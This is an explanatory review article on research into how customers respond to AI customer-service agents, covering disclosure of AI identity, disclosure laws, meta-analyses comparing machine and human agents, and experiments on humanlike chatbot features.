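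The bot's job may explain why this result differs from Luo and colleagues'. The bot only checked whether drivers were interested and told those who asked about money that someone would discuss the price later, so drivers didn't have to trust a machine with the deal. The sales agent in the earlier study had to persuade customers itself.

The response figure may also overstate the effect of disclosure. In the sample calls, the plain version opened with only a greeting and waited for the driver to answer. The disclosed version added "I am an AI customer service from YunYou Logistics" before the driver could speak. Some drivers may have reacted to the company's name or to an opening that sounded like an advertisement, rather than to the word "AI".

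Humanlike speech made up for the responses lost when the caller disclosed that it was an AI. The call with both changes scored about 2 points above the plain call, whereas it would have scored about 4 points below if the two effects had added together. Drivers who had just heard that the caller was an AI still responded more often when it said "um", so the fillers can't have worked only by hiding that fact.

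### Does the penalty persist with language models?

There is little field evidence on current AI agents. Grabe and Lübke (2025), in *Justification for AI Use*, registered an experiment in which an agent built on a language model phones customers of a large technology company to arrange appointments. The agent gives its name and the purpose of the call in both conditions, and in one it adds a sentence justifying the use of an AI for the task. The registration doesn't report results. Because the experiment tests a justification, it also may not show the effect of disclosure alone.

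Sales figures suggest that customers don't generally avoid generative AI. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) reports field experiments from 2023 and 2024 in which adding generative AI tools to an online retail platform raised sales by between 0% and 16.3%. The gains came mainly from more visitors buying, not from larger orders, and were greater among less experienced consumers. Product returns and customer ratings got no worse. But these experiments compared shopping with and without the tools, and a useful tool could raise sales even if knowing that it was an AI put some people off.

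Another recent experiment did vary a label, but on a text rather than a conversational partner. *When AI Disclosure Backfires* covers 152,634 users of an Asian website for car buyers between November 2024 and August 2025. They saw review summaries with an AI label, a label crediting a human editor, or no label, and the researchers tracked dealer appointments and purchases. The title suggests that the AI label had a negative effect. The cars' average price was about $62,000, so buyers had good reason to check where a summary came from, but they couldn't test its author by asking a question, as a customer can with Emma.

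Outside customer service, Schanke, Burtch and Ray had people play an investment game with an AI partner that spoke. They found no evidence that telling people the partner was autonomous affected trust.

None of these experiments repeats the 2019 test with a language-model agent, which would mean randomly disclosing or concealing that the agent is a machine in live customer conversations and counting purchases. The 79.7% figure therefore covers only scripted sales calls in 2019. It may be far too high for current AI agents, particularly when the customer started the conversation, but there is no newer figure to replace it.

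### How people talk to a machine

Beliefs can also affect the conversation. In 2016 Kevin Corti and Alex Gillespie studied repair, meaning attempts to fix a misunderstanding, such as asking what the other person meant. Their participants, who were not customers, talked to Cleverbot, a chatbot that often replied oddly. Some read its replies on a screen, while others sat opposite a person who repeated the replies aloud from an earpiece. The researchers told only some participants that software had composed the words.

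People made fewer attempts to repair misunderstandings when the words appeared on a screen, and also when they knew the words came from software. The screen comparison doesn't separate the effect of belief from the effect of having a human body in the room. The second comparison isolates belief better, because the words came from the same source and only the participants' knowledge differed. People seem to make less effort to reach an understanding with a partner they think cannot really understand.

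This could matter a good deal in customer service. If Emma takes "the second order" to mean the wrong parcel, a customer who thinks Emma is a person may ask what she meant, while one who knows Emma is software may give up or ask for a representative. However, the Cleverbot conversations had no task to complete, and a customer who needs a refund has a strong reason to correct a misunderstanding. The Italian telephone customer, for example, kept rewording a request to Angie.

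Many companies use one chat window for both an AI agent and human employees, who take over the requests the software can't handle. In a field experiment and an online experiment on this kind of service, customers wrote in a more human-oriented style if they learned, before or during the chat, that employees were involved. They seem to have done so because they cared what impression they made when a person might read their messages. This style created more work for the employees, because the chatbot could handle fewer requests alone. Customers may therefore benefit from writing tersely to machines, at least with older software that handles short requests best.

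### Work with an AI partner

People also give a machine different work than they give a person. In a study of teamwork rather than customer service, *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2026) randomly assigned 2,234 Americans to work with either another person or an AI partner on advertisements for a think tank's annual report. The AI partner could chat, write and edit text, and choose or generate images in the same workspace as the person. The only task reserved for the person was submitting an advertisement.

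People with an AI partner delegated 17% more work and made 73% fewer direct edits to the text than people with a human partner. Teams with an AI also sent 56% more messages, so the people were not ignoring their partner. A larger share of their messages were about the task, with more suggestions, instructions and planning. Messages between two people more often expressed concern or built rapport.

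Random assignment shows that the type of partner caused these differences, but it does not show that people's beliefs about the partner did. People will probably ask an AI partner for more text if it can produce text within seconds, whatever they believe it to be. The study therefore also recorded whether participants recognised an AI partner as an AI. Those who recognised it wrote more about the task and less about personal matters.

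Ju and Aral suggest that people are polite to any partner by default and that recognising the partner as an AI lets them drop the habit. That is plausible, but recognition was not randomly assigned. A participant who gives brisk orders may discover the AI because it obeys instantly and never objects, in which case the brisk style came first. People who use AI at work may also be both quicker to recognise it and more used to giving it instructions. In Yan and colleagues' team chats, participants could barely tell AI teammates from human ones, so people may sometimes adapt to how a partner behaves without working out what it is.

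Personal messages were associated with higher productivity in teams of two people but with worse results in teams with an AI, where task-focused messages were associated with more and better advertisements. A customer who knows that Emma is software may similarly lose nothing by skipping the small talk, although parcel enquiries leave little room for it.

What people ask an AI for may depend on how they see it, as well as on whether they recognise it as a machine. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) studied personal questions, such as whether to leave a job, and included an experiment with 520 people on perceptions of AI and humans. People who saw AI as warmer were more likely to ask it for a judgement or decision rather than for information or help thinking the question through. The customer-service equivalent would be asking "Which plan should I take?" instead of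 "What does each plan cost?" This is an association, so it doesn't show that making an AI agent warmer would lead customers to hand over more decisions.

### What the combined evidence shows

The results of a single experiment depend heavily on its setting, but two meta-analyses have pooled hundreds of experiments. *Automated Versus Human Agents* (Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues, 2026) combined 943 results from 327 studies in marketing and related settings. Each study compared a human with a robot, a chatbot or an algorithm, which here means software that gives an answer without holding a conversation.

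They expressed each result as a correlation (r), which is negative if people responded worse to the machine. They called a machine equivalent to a human if the correlation was no lower than −0.1. The table adds the approximate gap in standard deviations, calculated as 2r/√(1 − r²).

| Response | Correlation (r) | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| How humanlike the agent seems | −0.380 | −0.82 |
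| How warm it seems | −0.227 | −0.47 |
| How competent it seems | −0.135 | −0.27 |
| Opinion of the agent | −0.193 | −0.39 |
| Opinion of the company | −0.074 | −0.15 |
| Intentions towards the agent | −0.217 | −0.44 |
| Intentions towards the company | −0.120 | −0.24 |
| Behaviour towards the agent, such as choosing it | −0.021 | −0.04 |
| Behaviour towards the company, such as buying | −0.014 | −0.03 |
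| Other behaviour, such as accuracy on a task | −0.038 | −0.08 |

Customers' responses to machine and human agents differ most in their impressions of the agent, less in their opinions of the company, and hardly at all in their behaviour. Gelbrich and colleagues conclude that customers may be sceptical of machines but choose them and buy from them as they would with humans.

For AI agents in customer service, that conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. Only 92 of the 943 results concern behaviour, and of those, about three-quarters come from algorithms and eight from chatbots. Even for all machines together, the estimate for behaviour towards the company is compatible with a correlation as low as about −0.12, which would not meet the researchers' definition of equivalence.

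In Zhou and colleagues' meta-analysis of 468 results, people liked machines less than humans by 0.35 standard deviations on average, and by 0.59 in service encounters. A gap of 0.59 means that the average rating of a machine is lower than about 72% of the ratings of humans. People also rated machines as less competent, by 0.46 standard deviations. The machines performed as well as the humans, so poor service can't explain these gaps.

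Yet people performed their own tasks about equally well with either partner (a gap of 0.01) and revealed about as much personal information (0.03). Zhou and colleagues also found no reliable difference in satisfaction. That seems at odds with the lower service ratings that Castelo and colleagues found for supposed bots, but satisfaction varied widely between the pooled studies.

In this meta-analysis, the likeability gap was 0.54 where the machine and the human looked different, but only 0.06, and not significant, where they looked the same. The dislike may therefore come less from knowing that a partner is a machine than from seeing or hearing that it is one. The service studies may have been the ones in which appearances differed most, as when a robot replaces a waiter. The researchers tested appearance and service setting one at a time, so the data can't separate their effects.

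Both meta-analyses mostly cover older technology. Gelbrich and colleagues' search ended in June 2023. Zhou and colleagues' search ended in February 2024 and found no studies of generative AI that met their criteria. In Gelbrich and colleagues' data, chatbots compared better with humans in more recent studies, although that analysis had to leave out some of the usual controls. If the trend has continued, current AI agents should face a smaller penalty than these averages suggest.

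### Why dislike need not change what customers do

Customers' ratings of Emma reflect what they think of the agent, but most of what they do concerns the parcel. They may find a machine cold and still accept the new delivery date, because refusing it would hurt only themselves. This fits Gelbrich and colleagues' results, where the gaps are largest in opinions of the agent, smaller in opinions of the company and smallest in behaviour.

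The exceptions support this account, because the behaviours that do change either benefit the partner or depend on conscience. In Zhou and colleagues' analysis, people shared less with machines and also showed less moral engagement with them (by 0.38 standard deviations), a measure that includes moral acts, moral intentions and guilt. A customer might therefore exaggerate a refund claim more readily to an AI agent than to a person, though none of these results tests that directly.

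Customers may also prefer a machine, even if it seems cold, when they believe it won't judge them. According to Gelbrich and colleagues, people responded better to chatbots than to humans in embarrassing situations, such as buying an antifungal treatment, with a predicted correlation of +0.28.

Some of the gap between attitudes and actions may come from how researchers measure them. About 70% of the studies in Gelbrich and colleagues' analysis asked people to respond to a described scenario. In Zhou and colleagues' analysis, people who imagined an interaction rated machines 0.71 standard deviations lower on qualities such as rapport and empathy, while those who interacted with one showed no such difference (+0.08). People who imagine a service robot may be reporting their preconceptions about robots, which may fade once they use one.

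Correlations can also make a large loss of sales look small. For two equal groups, the correlation between disclosure and buying is half the difference between their purchase rates, divided by the standard deviation of purchases across both groups. These invented purchase rates show the correlations when disclosure cuts purchases by 80%, about as much as in the 2019 sales calls.

| Bought without disclosure | Bought with disclosure | Correlation |
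|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | −0.25 |
| 5% | 1% | −0.12 |
| 2% | 0.4% | −0.07 |

In the last row, the company has lost four-fifths of its sales, but the correlation is within the range that Gelbrich and colleagues call equivalent. Few people buy in either group, so a person's group only weakly predicts whether they bought. An average correlation near zero for behaviour therefore doesn't rule out very large losses in sales.

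Luo and colleagues' result is thus less of an outlier than it first appears. It comes from a setting where customers lost nothing by walking away and the disclosure came before the offer. The truck drivers could hang up just as easily, and some did stop responding, but those who wanted work stayed. In ordinary customer service, where customers need something from the company, believing the agent is a machine should have less effect on whether they complete their task. It could still affect how they word their messages, whether they correct misunderstandings and how soon they ask for a human.

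### What companies must tell customers

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers of AI systems that deal directly with people to design them so that people learn they are interacting with an AI. They must be told this clearly, and no later than their first interaction. The main exception is where it would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The requirement rules out the late disclosure that reduced the penalty in Luo and colleagues' experiment.

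California's 2018 bot law is narrower. It forbids using a bot online to mislead people in California about its artificial identity, if the purpose is to deceive them about the content of the communication in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. A company that clearly discloses the bot is not liable. The law fits a sales chat on a retailer's website better than a phone call, and it may not cover an AI agent that only traces lost parcels.

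A disclosure changes behaviour only if customers notice it. Those who overlook a small "AI assistant" label above the chat will keep treating the agent as whatever they already took it to be. Aissist, a company that sells AI agents, quotes a 2026 report by the communications firm Twilio in which 81% of brands said their AI identifies itself immediately, while only 22% of consumers said it does. The consumers weren't necessarily describing the same brands, and some may have forgotten a notice they had read.

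## Does a more humanlike agent serve customers better?

A company that must disclose that its agent is an AI can still choose how humanlike to make it. The retailer with the missing parcel could give Emma a face, a warm voice and a sense of humour, or replace Emma with a plain "automated service centre". Either could be better for the company, the customer or both. For example, a friendly manner could benefit the company at the customer's expense by persuading the customer to accept a poor offer.

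### Satisfied customers and humanlike agents

People who remember an AI agent as humanlike also tend to remember being satisfied with it. In *Service encounters with virtual agents*, Söderlund and Oikarinen (2021) asked 209 people in the UK to recall one memorable encounter with a company's virtual agent, usually a website chatbot. Participants rated the agent's humanness and their satisfaction on ten-point scales. In the main statistical model, people who rated the agent one standard deviation higher for humanness were 0.45 standard deviations more satisfied. The simple correlation between the two ratings was stronger, at about 0.65.

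The survey found no uncanny valley. A curve that allowed satisfaction to dip for nearly human agents explained 43.4% of the variation, compared with 42.8% for a straight line. But the average humanness rating was only 4.79, so few of these agents could have seemed human enough for a dip to appear.

Söderlund and Oikarinen's survey cannot support their advice that companies make their agents seem as human as possible. It found an association between satisfaction and humanness ratings given by the same people, and satisfaction could just as well have raised the humanness ratings. Lu and colleagues' finding on trust in retail chats has the same limitation. Rese and Witthohn, who ran an experiment with 300 people on how chatbots recover from mistakes, write that a good recovery can restore both perceived humanness and satisfaction.

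A third factor, such as whether the agent solved the problem, could also have raised both ratings. If it were the only link between them, then

correlation between the ratings = (factor's correlation with humanness) × (factor's correlation with satisfaction)

If solving the problem alone produced the correlation of 0.65 between humanness and satisfaction ratings, it would need a correlation of about 0.8 with each. That is plausible for satisfaction but less so for humanness. Solving the problem probably explains part of the link, and the rest probably comes from people's general impression of the encounter, a real effect of humanness, or both.

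Even if a more humanlike agent did serve customers better, a company would still not know what to change. About half of the agents had a name and a quarter had a face, but neither feature was reliably related to how human the agents seemed to people. Ratings of an agent's capacity for emotion and morality were much better predictors, but those qualities are harder for a company to add than a portrait.

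### A chatbot that bought used clothes

Experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning customers to different versions of an agent. Schanke, Burtch and Ray (2020) did this in *Estimating the Impact of 'Humanizing' Customer Service Chatbots*, with real customers of an American retailer that buys and sells women's used clothing. A chatbot on Facebook Messenger asked customers what they wanted to sell, offered a price, and collected the details needed for a shipping label.

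The researchers gave each customer's chatbot none, some or all of three humanlike features. The first was a set of social cues (a human name, casual language, a typing indicator and read receipts). The second was a delay that matched a typing speed of 70 words a minute, and the third was a joke just before the offer. The table shows what estimated share of the 323 customers completed the process in late 2018.

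| Humanlike features | Customers who completed |
|---|---|
| None | 2.6% |
| One | 9.3% |
| Two | 7.6% |
| Three | 13.4% |

Only the difference between no features and all three was statistically significant, and it depends on very few people. The paper's percentages imply that one of about 43 customers who used the plain chatbot gave a name and phone number, compared with seven of about 44 who used the version with all three features. A second experiment in 2019 makes the result more credible. Among 546 customers, adding only the social cues to the plain chatbot raised completion by about 5 percentage points (p = 0.046).

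The humanlike features seem to have worked mainly when the chatbot asked for personal information. By the same reconstruction, four users of the plain chatbot gave the size of their box, two gave an address and one gave a name and phone number. Seven users of the most humanlike version gave a box size, and all seven also gave the other details. Schanke and colleagues suggest that the humanlike features made customers more willing to share personal details, though they call this analysis exploratory.

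Customers probably did not mistake the chatbot for a person. In a separate test with 54 paid online participants, the most humanlike version scored 2.97 out of 6 for human-likeness, while human assistants doing the same job scored 3.93. In another small test, participants liked the chatbot slightly better when it called itself a "Customer Service Chatbot" than when it used a human name.

### More sensitive to the offer

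The retailer normally paid $3.50 per item, but the researchers varied the offer at random, in most cases by less than a dollar. This let them test whether human-likeness changed how much the price mattered. Their model has the form

chance of completing = base rate + effect of features + slope × (offer − average offer)

The change in completion for each extra dollar per item was −6 percentage points for the plain chatbot, −1 with one humanlike feature, +3 with two and +15 with all three. Only the difference between the plain chatbot and the one with all three features was statistically significant. By these estimates, the most humanlike chatbot would complete about 5% of transactions at $3.00 an item, 13% at $3.50 and 20% at $4.00.

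Schanke and colleagues argue that customers dealing with a humanlike chatbot began to judge whether the offer was fair, as they would when bargaining with a person. They cite experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts or rejects the split, and a rejection leaves both with nothing. In some experiments, people rejected low offers from humans more often than the same offers from computers, but another found the reverse.

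The data record only whether customers completed the sale, not whether they bargained. A simpler explanation is that the humanlike chatbot kept undecided customers in the conversation longer. Price matters most to such customers, so the group would respond more to the offer even if no individual customer viewed it differently. The slope for the plain chatbot also means little, because almost nobody completed a sale with it at any price.

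On either explanation, the retailer gained transactions but had more to lose from a low offer. It is less clear whether customers gained. Some who would otherwise have given up on the process presumably sold clothes they wanted to get rid of, but the study did not measure whether they were pleased with the deal.

### Angry customers

Those customers had come to sell something, and most had no obvious reason to be upset. But many people contact customer service because something has gone wrong. *Blame the Bot* (Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a humanlike chatbot helps when the customer is already angry.

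Researchers analysed 461,689 chats between customers of a telecommunications company and its chatbot, which had a woman's name, a cartoon portrait and a page listing her likes and dislikes. All customers met the same chatbot, so the researchers counted how often each one used its name, as a sign of treating it like a person. Among customers whose messages contained angry words, those who used the name more often gave lower satisfaction ratings. There was no such pattern among customers whose messages contained no angry words.

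This evidence is weak. Customers rated only 7.5% of the chats, and the combined effect of anger and name use was barely significant. An angry customer may also use a name sarcastically, as in "Well done, Emma", after the chatbot has failed. Poor service would then explain both the name use and the low rating.

The researchers therefore ran experiments in which participants imagined a problem with a camera they needed for a trip. In the angry version, they had also waited on hold and been passed between representatives. Participants then used a scripted chatbot, mostly by choosing from menus. The chatbot was called either "the Automated Customer Service Center" or "Jamie, the Customer Service Assistant", which had a face and used the word "I". The chatbot ended by promising that a representative would be in touch, so it was unclear whether the problem would be solved.

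The table shows average satisfaction, rated from one to five stars. The first two rows come from an experiment with 197 people, and the third comes from a separate experiment with sad participants.

| Participant's mood | Automated center | Jamie |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 3.16 | 3.44 (not significant) |
| Angry | 2.58 | 2.09 |
| Sad | 1.90 | 2.53 |

Jamie lowered satisfaction among angry participants but raised it among sad ones. Crolic and colleagues explain that anger, unlike sadness, makes people look for someone to blame and punish.

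In an experiment with 171 people, angry participants were less inclined to buy the camera after dealing with Jamie, the humanlike chatbot, than after dealing with the automated center. Their intention to buy averaged 2.73 out of 7 with Jamie and 3.57 with the automated center. Among neutral participants, it made no significant difference which chatbot they dealt with.

### Did high expectations cause the harm?

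Crolic and colleagues attribute the harm to disappointment. Before the chat, participants expected more help from Jamie (5.50 out of 7) than from the automated center (4.94). Afterwards, they rated the help they got about equally (3.88 for Jamie and 4.09 for the automated center). Neutral participants were disappointed too, but under this explanation only angry participants punished the company for it.

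If unmet expectations cause the harm, it should disappear when the chatbot meets them. The researchers tested this with 365 people, all given the angry story. When the outcome was unclear, participants rated the company 5.06 out of 7 after the automated center, 4.69 after Jamie without a face and 4.28 after Jamie with a face. When the chatbot answered their questions fully, the ratings did not differ significantly between versions.

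Lowering expectations should also help. Before the chat, some of the 302 angry participants in the last experiment read a warning that the chatbot might not manage and that they shouldn't get their hopes up. The table shows their average rating of the company, out of 7.

| Warning | Automated center | Jamie |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.63 | 3.90 |
| "Please don't get your hopes too high" | 4.25 | 4.32 |

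The warning removed the gap, but partly because ratings of the company fell among people who used the automated center. The plain chatbot with no warning had the highest average. A company that warns customers about Jamie may therefore be fixing a problem it could have avoided by leaving out the name and face.

These experiments make disappointment a plausible cause but don't prove it. The estimated effect through expectations was small and did not differ significantly between angry and neutral participants. All the experiments also used imagined anger, which probably differs from the anger of someone whose own trip is at risk.

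### Relief and recognition after a failure

More recent work suggests that upset customers may benefit from an agent that is less humanlike in one respect and more so in another. *Human-like AI not always the answer in customer service* (Septianto, 2026) describes two sets of studies from the University of Queensland (UQ). Septianto's UQ staff profile, *Felix Septianto*, lists the papers as *Relief through digital modalities*, by Mai Nguyen and colleagues, and *Emotionally competent robots*, by David Goyeneche and colleagues.

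In the first study, people who had experienced a service failure felt more relief after using a text chatbot than after using a voice bot. People who felt more relief also rated the service more highly. Septianto suggests that typing is slower and more deliberate than speaking, which gives customers time to calm down.

A voice bot is more humanlike than a text chatbot, but it also requires customers to speak, wait for their turn and remember what they heard. Any of these could reduce the relief customers feel. The comparison is therefore better evidence about which channel to offer upset customers than about whether to make an agent humanlike. If typing calms people, a text chatbot with a human name might work as well as one without.

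In the second set of studies, a service robot told an angry customer either "I understand you are feeling angry" or "I understand you are feeling bad". Customers were more satisfied when the robot named the anger, and they thought it more emotionally competent. The two sentences are equally polite and humanlike in form, so the benefit seems to come from identifying the emotion accurately. Replies that address what the user has just written have a similar benefit.

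Septianto's article reports the direction of these effects but not their size, so they can't be compared with the drop in satisfaction that Jamie caused. Companies would also have to detect the emotion correctly, because a customer who is worried about a parcel may dislike being told that she is angry.

A humanlike voice can help after a service failure if the company offers no compensation. Bruder and Paul, in *Service robot failure*, report five studies in which service robots made mistakes. A humanlike voice improved customers' evaluations when they received no compensation, apparently because they felt more supported, but made no difference when they received money. The University of Augsburg's account of the research, by Rutsatz (2026), also describes the voice as a source of support, in addition to any compensation.

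This result is hard to reconcile with *Blame the Bot*, where a human name and face made things worse for angry customers whose problem was still unsolved. The studies differ in several ways, and a sympathetic voice may comfort people in a way that a still portrait cannot. Customers who have just been let down by a robot may also be more disappointed than angry, which would make them more like the sad participants who preferred Jamie.

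### Mood, task and competence

The table arranges the experiments by the customer's situation. For ratings, it gives the difference as a share of the scale's range.

| Situation | More humanlike feature | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling clothes, mood not measured | name, delay and joke | completed sales | +11 percentage points |
| Neutral, outcome unclear | name, face and "I" | satisfaction | +7% (not significant) |
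| Sad, outcome unclear | name, face and "I" | satisfaction | +16% |
| Angry, outcome unclear | name, face and "I" | satisfaction | −12% |
| Angry, outcome unclear | name, face and "I" | rating of the company | −13% |
| Angry, questions answered | name, face and "I" | rating of the company | no significant difference |
| After a failure, with compensation | humanlike voice | evaluation | no difference |
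| After a failure, no compensation | humanlike voice | evaluation | better |

The agent's competence seems to matter more than the customer's mood, and human-likeness mainly affects customers who haven't yet got what they wanted. Among angry participants, answering their questions raised the company's average rating from 4.68 to 5.36 and removed the penalty for human-likeness. Compensation had a similar effect in Bruder and Paul's studies, where the voice had no further benefit once customers were compensated.

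The effect of the task is harder to isolate. The clothing retailer's customers had to trust the chatbot with an address and phone number, which may be why a friendly manner helped. Someone who only wants a delivery date has less need to trust the agent. Söderlund and Oikarinen expected humanness to matter more when the task was important, but found no reliable difference. However, nearly all their participants had recalled important tasks, so the survey provides little evidence about trivial ones.

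Opposite reactions to humanlike design in Brazil and Japan suggest that customers' tastes also vary in ways these categories miss. Listeners didn't always prefer the synthetic voices that sounded most human, so a company can't use human-likeness ratings in place of asking customers which agent they prefer.

### The case for humanlike design today

Supporters of humanlike design can reply that the harm came from bad chatbots. Jamie disappointed people because a menu-driven script could not do what her name and face led them to expect. An AI agent built on a current language model can understand an unusual complaint and, if the company lets it, issue a refund or rebook a delivery. Crolic and colleagues expected the difference between angry and other customers to shrink once AI became capable enough, though at the time they did not think that would happen soon.

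Supporters can also point out that most customers are not angry. *Blame the Bot* cites an estimate that up to 20% of call-centre conversations involve hostile customers. Suppose that one customer in five is angry and the rest are neutral, and take the satisfaction ratings at face value. Jamie's average effect would then be

0.2 × (−0.49) + 0.8 × (+0.28) = +0.13 stars

So Jamie would do slightly more good than harm. But the gain among neutral customers was not statistically significant, and if the true gain is zero, the average effect becomes −0.10. The calculation also weights all customers equally, although angry ones may be the most likely to leave.

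The clothing experiment is the strongest evidence in favour of humanlike design, because it measured real transactions and the researchers replicated its result. No comparable evidence shows that humanlike design drives real customers away. The telecommunications company's chats also involved real customers, but nobody assigned those customers to different chatbots.

However, a capable agent removes the risk of humanlike design and also much of the reason for it. When the camera company's chatbot answered every question, the Jamie persona did not improve angry participants' opinion of the company. In the clothing experiment, humanlike features helped a chatbot that could already do its job, but the plain version was very stiff and opened with "I am an automated service bot". A current language model is fluent and polite without any persona, so adding a name and a joke may achieve less than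 it did in 2018.

A company could test this by repeating the clothing experiment with a current AI agent. It would randomly assign customers to a plain or a humanlike version that can solve the same problems, and record each customer's mood at the start. Besides sales and satisfaction, it should measure whether the problem was solved and whether the customer had to contact the company again, because a customer may enjoy the conversation even if the problem isn't solved.
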